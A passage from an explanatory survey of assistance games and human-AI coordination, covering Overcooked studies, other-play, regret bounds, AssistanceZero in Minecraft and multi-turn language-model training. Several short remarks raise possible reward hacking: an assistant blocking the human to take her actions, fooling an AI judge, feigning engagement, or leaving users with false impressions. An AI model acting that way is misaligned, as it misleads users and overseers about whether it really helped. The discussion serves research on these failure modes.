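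The paper's main text does not mention assistance games. One of its authors made the connection when the paper was published, explaining that researchers can study coordination separately from preference learning by assuming that the assistant knows the true reward function, and that the Overcooked experiments do this.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each layout and split the recordings in half. They trained a human model on one half by behaviour cloning, which means fitting a neural network to predict what a person does in each situation. They trained a second model on the other half and used it only in tests, to stand in for a real person. Some of their assistants learned through self-play, or in a population of assistants that played with one another. Others began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the first human model. The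 assistants trained with the human model were solving an assistance POMDP with a known goal.

With the stand-in human, the self-play assistants scored far lower than they had with copies of themselves, and struggled to match an assistant that simply imitated people. The assistants trained with a human model did much better, though not as well as one trained with the stand-in itself. A separate test with a planning algorithm showed how much the human model's accuracy can matter. The planner did well with an exact model of the stand-in, but with the other human model, which came from the same kind of data, it sometimes got stuck in loops and did much worse.

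The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of assistant for all five layouts. The assistant trained with a human model earned more than its two rivals in three layouts and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant ($p = 0.01$ against self-play and $p < 0.01$ against the population-trained assistant) but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect the advantage shrank because people adapt. In the ring, self-play assistants usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the human until she gave way. Real people learn to give way, which the stand-in never did, so the scores with people partly measure how well they make up for a rigid partner.

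Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation for the benefit of the human model. The model behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so it exposes the assistant to more situations, which might help whether or not the model resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because the population-trained assistants should also have been more robust, but they had the same faults. Later results made this explanation more plausible.

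### Practising with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an assistant without any recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 partners separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. Save each one before training, when it reaches half of its final reward, and when it is fully trained.
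2. Freeze the resulting 96 partners, and train a new assistant to earn as much as possible with partners drawn from them at random.

Separately trained partners can settle on different conventions, and early versions of them play like beginners. Since the partners are frozen, the assistant has to adapt to them. In the corridor, it would meet some partners who keep left and others who keep right, so it would learn to watch which way the other player is heading. It would be inferring a hidden fact about its partner, much as an assistant in the full game infers a hidden goal. The pool of partners acts as its prior, so it may do badly with a person unlike anyone in the pool.

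Strouse and colleagues tested the method in their own version of Overcooked. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game, with and without the less skilled versions in the training pool.

| Test partner | All three versions in the pool | Only fully trained partners in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| human model | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| unfamiliar self-play partners | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| untrained partners | 8.6 | 1.0 |

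Training with 32 experts was therefore not enough, even though each had learned separately. Much of the benefit came from practising with partners who play badly. Also varying the partners' network designs brought no further improvement.

The method also did better than training with a human model, even when the test partner was another human model built in the same way. In an online study with 114 people, it scored higher than assistants trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human model, and participants strongly preferred it. Varied experience helped more than human data did, which supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted. The comparison may have favoured variety, because Strouse and colleagues built their human models from only five recorded games per layout, about a third as many as in the 2019 study. Even so, they report that their models played better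 than the earlier ones in three of the five layouts.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) aims for a variety of conventions. Its assistant, CoMeDi, played with 25 people in the ring layout. They scored higher with CoMeDi than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner ($p = 0.045$), but did not with any of the other three assistants. The researchers also looked at 5,000 situations from these games in which the conventions they had identified would lead to different behaviour. People's play fitted a recognisable convention in 2,349 of these situations (47%), meaning that one convention was more than 50% likely.

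More recent work relies less on guessing the convention in advance. *CooT* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to coordinate "in context", adapting to a partner from examples of that partner's behaviour without retraining. In its human study, participants cooked onion soup with seven different agents in each of three layouts. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) trains assistants whose behaviour the human can adjust directly, and reports that they collaborate better with people than a self-play baseline does. In the corridor, the human could use such a control to tell the assistant to keep left.

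Readers cannot rank all these methods by their published scores, because the 2019 study reports reward over 400 time steps and the 2021 study reports the number of soups over 540. The studies also used different versions of the game and different human partners.

### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

A pool of partners helps only if it contains something like the convention a real partner will use. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) looks instead for strategies that do not depend on an arbitrary convention. In its example, two strangers each pick one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Players trained by self-play settle on one of the nine because those give the higher reward. But nothing distinguishes the nine from each other, so two separately trained players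 pick the same one with probability 1/9, for an expected reward of about 0.11. If both picked the tenth lever, the only one that differs from the rest, they would get 0.9 every time.

Other-play finds that lever by making a small change to self-play. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its states and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In each training episode, each player sees and acts through its own randomly chosen relabelling. One player's third lever may be the other's seventh, so they cannot learn to meet there. The lever that pays 0.9 is the same for both under every relabelling. In general, other-play looks for

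$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, $J$ is their expected return and $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too. They also proved that no other stable pair of training methods earns more, provided that the methods cannot use labels to tell symmetrical options apart.

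They tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give hints about cards that their partner holds but cannot see. Carroll and colleagues mention earlier Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand. Randomly relabelling the colours during training would make such a code useless. Agents trained with other-play scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people.

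The proof applies less well to people, because people use labels. If 80% of them keep right in corridors, an assistant that keeps right will pass them successfully 80% of the time. Other-play treats the two sides as interchangeable, so an assistant trained with it might just as easily keep left.

Other-play can also leave a tie between strategies that respect every symmetry. Suppose the human and the assistant meet in the corridor repeatedly. Under one rule, the human stays on whichever side she used first and the assistant copies her. Under another, the assistant stays and the human copies it. Both rules treat left and right alike and lead to at most one collision, so other-play has no basis for choosing between them. But if the human and the assistant have learned different rules and collide at their first meeting, they will collide at every later one, either because both keep switching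 sides or because both stay where they are.

Researchers are still working on the method and on how to test it. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes a new variant. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) questions the common test of pairing agents trained by the same algorithm from different random seeds. These agents can share a network design and training settings, which might lead them to the same arbitrary convention. If so, they would pass the test and still fail with a person or an agent from another laboratory.

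### Letting the human lead

Only one player in an assistance game knows the goal, which offers one way to decide who should copy whom. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human sets the convention and the assistant follows. The paper reintroduces the hidden goal but analyzes the difficulty of computing a good joint policy separately from the difficulty of coordinating on one.

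The players repeat the earlier one-round game for $T$ rounds. After each round, both see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, but the assistant never sees the goal.

If a planner controlled both players, it would only have to choose a response to each human action. The human could then go through the resulting pairs of actions and responses and pick the one that best suits her goal. If $S$ is the set of pairs, its value for the goal $\theta$ is

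$$V(S, \theta) = \max\big\{\, r(a^H, a^R; \theta) \,:\, (a^H, a^R) \in S \,\big\}$$

This function is submodular, which means that adding a pair to a set never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set. In the earlier game with six recipes, two bell signals and three trays, tray A alone suits four recipes. If one signal already brings tray B, using the other signal for tray A adds only recipes 3 and 4.

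Because the problem has this structure, the planner can find a good approximate solution quickly. It first allows fractional choices, such as a weight of one half on tray A for each of two signals, and adjusts the weights after every round by a standard optimisation method. It then uses the weights as probabilities to pick one response for each signal. If a recipe needs tray A, the fractional solution counts it as fully served, because the weights for tray A add up to 1. If the planner draws the two responses independently, at least one signal brings tray A with probability $1 - (1/2)^2 = 3/4$. With $k$ signals and a weight of $1/k$ on each, the probability is $1 - (1 - 1/k)^k$, which falls towards $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as $k$ grows. The earlier hardness theorem implies that no fast algorithm is likely to beat this share of the optimum.

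The real game has no planner, so the human runs the planner's algorithm herself on the goals she has had so far and plays her half of the resulting plan. She ignores what the assistant does. The assistant does not know the plan, so for each human action it runs a separate learning algorithm that tries out responses and favours those that have produced more reward.

The assistant is aiming at a moving target, because its best responses change whenever the human's plan does. The paper therefore measures its performance by tracking regret, the reward lost compared with a benchmark that may change policy a limited number of times. The central lemma bounds the regret of the pair:

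$$R_T^{\alpha} \;\le\; R_T^{\alpha,\,\text{ext}}(\text{planner}) \;+\; R_T^{\text{track}}(\text{assistant};\, S_T) \;+\; \delta T$$

The planner's term is the regret the pair would have if both players followed the plan perfectly, measured against a share $\alpha$ of the best fixed joint policy's reward. The assistant's term is its tracking regret against a benchmark that may change as often as the plan does. The plan changes at most $S_T$ times with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the $\delta T$ term covers the case in which it changes more often. Setting $\delta = 1/T$ reduces this last term to 1.

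The proof of the lemma adds and subtracts the reward that the planned pair of policies would have earned. The gap between the benchmark's reward and the plan's reward is the planner's regret. The gap between the plan's reward and the reward actually earned is due entirely to the assistant, because the human plays her half of the plan exactly. The assistant's half changes at most $S_T$ times, so it is one of the benchmarks that tracking regret covers.

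The lemma shows that a good plan should also change rarely. The paper uses a planner whose regret and number of changes both grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The regret of a tracking algorithm that faces $S$ changes grows roughly as $\sqrt{TS}$. Leaving out logarithms and the numbers of actions, the total is therefore about

$$\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{T \cdot \sqrt{T}} = T^{1/2} + T^{3/4}$$

For large $T$, most of this bound comes from coordination. The average loss per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

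If the players can agree on a code beforehand, the human can use her actions to announce each change of plan. She plays an alarm, which is a random sequence of actions the players chose in advance, and then spells out the assistant's new policy in the code. With five actions for each player and 10,000 rounds, the alarm takes 12 rounds and the policy takes 5, so the players lose at most 17 rounds of reward per change. The chance that she ever plays the alarm by accident is less than one in 10,000. The total regret then grows only as $T^{1/2}$, apart from logarithms, so halving the average loss takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on $T^{1/2}$ by more than logarithmic factors. The paper leaves open whether the players could reach this rate without a code.

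These rates describe how regret grows but don't guarantee that the assistant will be useful soon. The full bounds also depend on the numbers of actions and on unstated constants. With five actions for each player and the constants set to 1, the bound without a code exceeds the players' maximum possible loss for about the first two trillion rounds. With a code, it does so for the first few hundred million. The algorithms may do far better in practice, and the paper says the dependence on the numbers of actions may be loose.

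The results also rest on assumptions that most assistance games do not meet. Every round ends after one exchange, so the assistant never has to plan ahead or wait for more information. The assistant also sees the reward it earned, which in a real kitchen would require the human to rate every tray. In the 2016 definition, it sees only states and actions.

The least realistic assumption is that the human runs the prescribed algorithm, which requires her to solve an optimisation problem in every round. If she instead follows stable habits that do not depend on what the assistant does, the assistant will still learn the best response to them, because tracking regret compares its play with the best responses to whatever she actually plays. But her habits may be a poor code, and the assistant cannot improve them.

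Finally, the human's sequence of goals must not depend on what the players do. The paper proves that an adversary who picks each goal after seeing the earlier rounds can keep any pair of learners from matching the best fixed joint policy. With three goals and two signals, some fixed joint policy would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds. But the adversary can always choose a goal that the learners will get right at most half the time, so they lose at least one sixth of a point per round compared with that policy. The guarantees also don't cover a person who isn't an adversary but whose goals depend on earlier rounds, such as someone who orders soup today because yesterday's sandwich was bad.

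### When only one player knows the goal

Most Overcooked experiments give both players the same goal and never change it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that this can leave out people's own preferences. In its example, a human prefers tomatoes and uses only those in her soups. An assistant trained with Fictitious Co-Play adds onions anyway, and the mixed soups are worth nothing. The assistant had practised with many partners, but all of them had learned to pursue the official score. The paper concludes that the training partners should also include some with other preferences, even ones that lower the official score.

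When an assistant is tested on a known goal, failure is easier to interpret than success. An assistant that keeps colliding with people when it knows the recipe will probably keep doing so when it doesn't. But if it works smoothly with them, it may only have learned to treat everything they do as a way of making that dish.

Once the goal is hidden, the assistant has to infer both the goal and the convention from the same behaviour. Take the human with a blue button and a red one, who is equally likely to want the blue object or the red one. Suppose the assistant gives probability $q$ to the convention that each button means the object of the same colour, and otherwise assumes that the colours are reversed. When she presses blue, its belief that she wants the blue object becomes

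$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}q}{\frac{1}{2}q + \frac{1}{2}(1-q)} = q$$

If $q$ is one half, the assistant learns nothing about her goal, no matter how often she presses the button. This is true even if the assistant is excellent at inferring goals under a known convention and at learning conventions for a known goal.

An assistant that is stuck can learn the convention by practicing with known goals. If it already knows that the person wants the blue object, seeing her ask for it with one press reveals the convention, which the assistant can use later when it doesn't know her goal. But this requires her to signal during practice. Two cooks who both know the recipe don't need to tell each other what they want, so ordinary practice in Overcooked may teach an assistant how a person moves around a kitchen but not how she would ask for a different soup.

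Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information*, trained a helper to understand such requests. In their maze game, two players take turns moving the same token, but each faces different walls. Only one player, the seeker, knows where the treasure is. When the seeker needs the helper to make a particular move, it signals by making a detour. The helper removes the shortest route from the seeker's path and interprets the rest as a request to go right, up, left or down. It learned this code from 100 recorded paths, with the seeker confirming whether each interpretation was correct.

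In new mazes, the helper's success rate was 62% higher than a guessing helper's on a nine-by-nine grid and 73% higher on a twelve-by-twelve one. Its success rates were within 4–7% of those of a helper that the seeker could instruct directly, though it took more steps. Both players were computer programs, and the seeker used the same code throughout. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn a stable code and use it for goals it has not been told, but it does not test whether people would signal so consistently.

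## Combining the pieces in a large game

The helper in the maze had to learn a code of only four requests. In a larger game, an assistant has to infer the goal, predict what the human will do next and plan its own actions at the same time. Laidlaw and colleagues made the main attempt to do this with more than about ten goals. They designed a game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, trained an assistant for it with an algorithm they call AssistanceZero, and tested the assistant with real people.

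### The building game

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations. Each location holds one of ten block types, including air. On every turn, a player can do nothing, move one step, place a block or break one. Because the location and the block type are part of the action, there are more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. An episode can last 1,500 turns.

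The goal is a complete blueprint of a house, which only the human sees. The two players cannot talk, but each sees what the other builds. Whenever either places or breaks a block, both gain 1 point if the structure gets closer to the blueprint and lose 1 if it gets further away. The blueprints come from houses that people designed freely in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down some of the larger houses and set some aside for testing.

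The number of goals rules out the earlier methods. The coordinator from the 2016 reduction would have to choose among more than $20{,}000^{10^{400}}$ decision rules, and QMDP would have to solve a separate MDP for every possible house. But houses have regular shapes, so the assistant can infer a lot about a house from a few blocks. It can also help dig out the foundation while knowing very little of the blueprint, though it needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

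### Why ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the human's behaviour with a model that imitates recorded players, which turns the game into an assistance POMDP. They then trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO runs many episodes and makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but learned to build almost nothing when it couldn't.

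To see why, suppose that an untrained assistant places one block in ten correctly. Each block then has an expected reward of $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so PPO makes building less likely. An assistant that interpreted the human's moves well enough to be right 70% of the time would earn an average of 0.4 per block, but it can discover this only by building, and it mostly stops building before it does. The reward is also noisy, because it includes the human's blocks, which the assistant controls only indirectly, and because even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point.

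The table shows the effect of several attempted remedies, each added to the previous ones, and of AssistanceZero. The results are averages over 1,000 episodes with unfamiliar houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
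| … and rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and trained to place correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions makes the signal less noisy, but it also changes the game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might prevent the human from acting so that it can take her actions itself. They also trained PPO's network to predict the blueprint as a side task. This did not help, and when they added it to the best version of PPO, the assistant's share of the house fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. PPO has no explicit way to use such a prediction when choosing an action.

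### Predicting first, then searching

AssistanceZero makes the prediction part of the planning. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and that chooses each move by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules, which determine the position after every move and the winner at the end. An assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks are right, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. Its neural network takes in the history of play and has four outputs:

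- a policy, which gives the probability of each action the assistant might take
- a value, which estimates the reward still to come
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each block type at each location in the blueprint
- a prediction of the human's next action

The network can handle so many goals because it predicts separate probabilities for each location. Storing a probability for each of $10^{400}$ houses would be impossible, but ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations come to only 11,000 numbers. These numbers leave out how the locations depend on one another. For example, if the walls are either all stone or all wood, the network can only give each wall block even odds of being stone or wood. This omission matters little here, because the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the odds at that location. Once the human places a stone block, the network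 can raise the odds of stone along the whole wall.

Before each action, the assistant simulates many possible continuations of the game:

1. From the current history $h$, it picks the action $a^R$ with the highest value of
$$Q(h, a^R) + c\, \pi(a^R \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{b} N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a^R)}$$
Here $Q$ is the average return of the earlier simulations that took this action, $N$ is the number of those simulations, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours actions that the policy output considers likely but the search has rarely tried.
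2. It draws a human action at random from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the next state and estimates the reward from the goal prediction.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that no earlier simulation has visited. It then runs the network on that history and uses the value output to update the averages along the path.

After the simulations, the assistant favours the actions it tried most often. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.7 at some location, the estimated reward for placing stone there is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

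The search also accounts for what the assistant might learn. With even odds of stone and wood, guessing a wall block earns 0 on average. But if the simulated human places a stone block, the network might then give stone a probability of 0.9, so each later wall block would earn 0.8 on average. The search can compare acting now with acting after that observation, which QMDP cannot do.

Only the human's action is evidence about the goal, so the search estimates the assistant's reward from the prediction made before the human acts and the human's reward from the prediction made afterwards. Suppose the earlier prediction gives even odds that stone belongs at a location, and the human then places stone there. Using that prediction would value her action at 0, although she knows what she wants and is probably right.

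The network learns from games with the simulated human. After each batch of games, training adjusts it to reduce this loss, averaged over turns:

$$\begin{aligned} L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big[ &\lambda_1 D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2 \big(V(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log p(\theta \mid h_t) \\ &+ \lambda_4 D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, p_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log p(a_t^H \mid h_t) \Big] \end{aligned}$$

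$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, $G_t$ is the discounted reward that followed turn $t$, and the $\lambda$s are weights.

| Term | What it trains the network to do |
|---|---|
| $\lambda_1$ | choose the actions that the search chose |
| $\lambda_2$ | predict the reward that followed |
| $\lambda_3$ | give the true blueprint a high probability |
| $\lambda_4$ | keep its goal prediction close to the one it made when it played that turn |
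| $\lambda_5$ | give the human's actual next action a high probability |

The $\lambda_3$ term uses the true blueprint, which the simulator provides during training. The $\lambda_4$ term keeps the goal prediction from adapting too closely to the most recent houses. In a smaller test, removing this term reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25% to 18%, though the margins of error overlap. Removing the network's memory reduced the share to about zero, which is expected because the assistant must gather evidence over many turns.

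After training, the assistant can play without the search. When it followed only the network's policy output, it built 27.3% of the house, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation during play.

### Eight models of a human builder

These results used a single model of the human, so Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight models. They recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes. In half of the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

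Two of the models use no human data and learned to build houses for reward. One used PPO, to approximate Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero. Three models imitate the recordings of people building alone, people building with help, or both. The remaining three use piKL, which adds tree search to an imitation model so that the simulated person pursues the goal without departing far from human habits.

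The table shows how well each model predicted the actions of people building alone and how quickly it built houses by itself. The prediction error is a cross-entropy, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to what people did.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
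| imitation, recordings of people alone | 2.11 | 30% | 58% |
| imitation, recordings with a helper | 2.13 | 40% | 71% |
| imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, recordings of people alone | 2.18 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, recordings with a helper | 2.25 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The models trained only for reward build much faster than people and predict their actions badly. The imitation models predict people's next actions best but build too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate over a long episode. The piKL models predict slightly less well but build at a human pace. Both results depend on how closely the search is set to follow the imitation model. A looser setting completed 82% of the house in ten minutes with an error of 2.28, and a stricter one completed 65% with an error of 1.91.

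Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-trained models produced the worst. As Milli and Dragan found with goal inference, the best predictor of behaviour was not the most useful model. The researchers used the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all the recordings in their remaining experiments.

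The imitation models also use the history of play, unlike the human in the paper's formal definition. This improved their predictions, and it lets one model represent people of different skill, since a person's early moves show how well she builds.

### Comparisons with other assistants and tests with people

Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good assistance, and finally apply RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues reproduced the first two stages in Minecraft. They had an imitation model build 10,000 houses, then trained a network that couldn't see the blueprints to predict the model's actions. The resulting assistant acts only when it predicts the human's next move with high confidence, much as a code-completion tool does. After trying 540 combinations of training settings, they fine-tuned a copy of this network to imitate the experienced helper.

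With the chosen piKL model as the human, the pretrained and fine-tuned assistants each built less than 3% of the house and saved the simulated human four or five actions out of 245. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and saved it 66 actions. This comparison favours AssistanceZero, which was trained with the same simulated human and on the true reward. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded episodes of the helper to learn from.

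The human study is a fairer test. Each of 16 participants practised building a house, then built it four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human who could not see the blueprint. The researchers varied the order because people get faster with practice. They also didn't tell participants which assistant they had.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness out of 5 (90% confidence interval) |
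|---|---|
| fine-tuned | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone ($p < 0.05$ on a one-sided test). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, but said the fine-tuned assistant did not help at all.

AssistanceZero can train an assistant that helps real people in a game far too large for exact methods. The assistant learns an approximate best response to one fixed human model. No theorem guarantees that training comes close to the best possible assistant, and nobody knows how well the best one would do, though the human expert's rating suggests there is room for improvement. The method also omits the part of the original game that involves finding a better strategy for the human. If people could make themselves much clearer by adopting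 a new code, training would not discover it.

The largest gap in the comparison is the absence of RLHF, the method Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace. They explain that RLHF usually has a single agent and its raters compare single responses. In Minecraft, raters would have to decide whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up, and more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements. This is a good reason not to copy the standard procedure exactly, but raters could compare longer stretches of play. Until someone tries this, the experiment shows only that AssistanceZero outperforms the two stages that come before RLHF.

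### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues end by proposing that developers train language models in the same way.

| Part of the game | Minecraft | Chat | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| actions | moving, placing and breaking blocks | messages | messages and code |
| hidden goal | a blueprint | a written description of a task | a set of tests that the code should pass |
| human model | imitation with planning | a language model playing a user, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats | the same |
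| reward | progress towards the blueprint | another language model's verdict on whether the conversation completed the task | tests passed |

They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions, because its reward depends on the whole conversation and the user may need several messages to explain the task. They also expect less deception, because an assistant that falsely convinced the simulated user it had finished would still get a low score from a judge that had read the task description. However, the judge is a language model too, and an assistant might learn to fool it instead.

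Tests are harder to fool, but they check only what their writers thought of. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest hiding some of the tests from the human, so the assistant has a reason to fix bugs she wouldn't notice. This departs from the 2016 definition, in which the human knows the whole goal.

Researchers have since built many of these components, but usually without the formalism of assistance games, and sometimes without the shared reward that those games require. *GTAlign* (2025) models conversations with users as a game, but it gives the user and the language model separate payoffs. In its example, the user's vague questions and the model's direct answers reinforce each other, although both would do better if the user asked detailed questions and the model included follow-up questions in its answers. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang,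 Gu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives up the shared reward. Its drone-racing coach aims to make learners better at flying alone, while the learners want to fly well now. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses no explicit goal.

### Training over many turns

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to the coding proposal. An assistant gets a short description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask about the details. A language model plays the user and can see a reference solution, which it may describe but not copy. The assistant earns 1 if its code passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. In a second task, the assistant designs a web page, and the simulated user describes how each draft differs from a page only the user can see. Zhou and colleagues frame this as a POMDP whose hidden part never changes. Mathematically, this is an assistance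 POMDP, although they do not present it as an assistance game.

Their main difficulty is telling which questions helped, because the reward comes only at the end. They train a second model, called a critic, to score each turn, and give it the reference solution. Suppose the assistant asks what the function should do with an empty list. If the reference code has a special rule for empty lists, the critic can give that question a high score. Like AssistanceZero, the method uses the hidden goal during training but not afterwards. It raised success rates by 6 percentage points compared with other multi-turn methods, and allowed a model with 8 billion parameters to match or exceed GPT-4o on these tasks. The simulated user always has an exact goal, whereas real users may have only a general idea of what they want.

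Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each response by simulating what might follow it. If $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the response $m_j$, and $g$ is the user's hidden goal, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup \text{future turns} \mid g)\big]$$

$R^*$ scores the whole conversation by combining success at the task with a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. To save computation, Wu and colleagues simulate only a few future turns. The formula gives a clarifying question credit for the better answer it makes possible, as an assistance game would. But the engagement rating does not depend on the user's goal, so an assistant could earn some reward for seeming interested even if this did not help the user.

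They report an average relative improvement in task performance of 18.5% over the best comparison model. The absolute gains were modest. For example, the share of coding problems solved rose from 11% to 13%, and the share of mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. The results from 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant are more persuasive. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant, and people spent 10.4% less time.

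Both of these projects used a language model that had been told to play a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) instead trains a model on the user's side of real conversations and gives it only a general description of what the user wants. Preliminary tests suggested that a general description was more useful than a detailed one or none.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters by training copies of one assistant with different simulated users and keeping everything else the same. The simulated user and the judges knew the user's general intent, but the assistant did not. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original on WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations, and in a study with 283 people.

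| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| language model playing a user | 55% | 51% |
| the same, after a real opening message | 60% | not tested |
| the same, with a personality as well | 61% | not tested |
| model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68% | 58% |

Training against the role-playing model made no measurable difference when the assistant worked with people. It raised the assistant's scores with that simulated user, though, so a developer who tested only in simulation would have thought the training had worked. Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve the results, but using a larger fine-tuned one raised the WildBench figure to 75%. As in Minecraft, the simulated human was more useful when it had learned from real behaviour. The benefits were greatest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and the two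 kinds of training did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding.

These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues, whose assistant trained with a role-playing user and still did better with real people. The two studies used different language models, rewards and comparison assistants, any of which might explain the difference. Suh and colleagues cite AssistanceZero and use a set-up that closely resembles its chat proposal, but they describe this set-up as reinforcement learning with partial information, not as an assistance game.

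Developers can also let the simulated user provide the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the reward for each turn comes from either a separate judge or a rating that the simulated user produces with each reply. The second option needs no separate judge, but, like RLHF, it can reward an assistant for leaving the user with a false impression.

### Asking only when the answer matters

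Other researchers use the formalism explicitly to choose what a language model does during a conversation, rather than to train it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define a "conversational assistance game", in which the goal is an intent expressed in ordinary language and the shared reward includes a penalty for reading and answering messages. They fix a model of the user, which turns the game into an assistance POMDP. They note that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals and messages in natural language, so their method, REVOIR, looks only one step ahead.

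REVOIR has a language model propose a few possible intents and rate how well each fits the conversation. These ratings replace the exact probability of the user's message, which can depend on irrelevant features such as typing errors. If the assistant's answer ends the conversation, the choice comes down to comparing two values:

$$V^{\text{act}} = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, G(a, \theta), \qquad V^{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{reply}}\Big[\max_a \sum_\theta b'(\theta)\, G(a, \theta)\Big] - C$$

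$G$ is the value of an answer to someone with intent $\theta$, $b'$ is the belief after the user's reply, and $C$ is the cost of the question and the reply. (The cost of the final answer is the same in both cases, so these formulas leave it out.)

Suppose someone asks when the library opens. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she means on weekdays and a 30% chance that she means on the weekend, when the hours are different. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking her which she means subtracts 0.1. The expected score is 0.7 for answering at once and 0.9 for asking first, so the assistant asks. If it were 95% sure, it would answer at once.

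Many other methods choose the question that would reduce the assistant's uncertainty the most. If the assistant also has no idea whether she is going there to read or to borrow a book, these methods would choose to ask about that, because the answer would give 1 bit of information and asking about the day would give only 0.88. But the opening hours are the same for readers and borrowers, so the answer wouldn't help the assistant.

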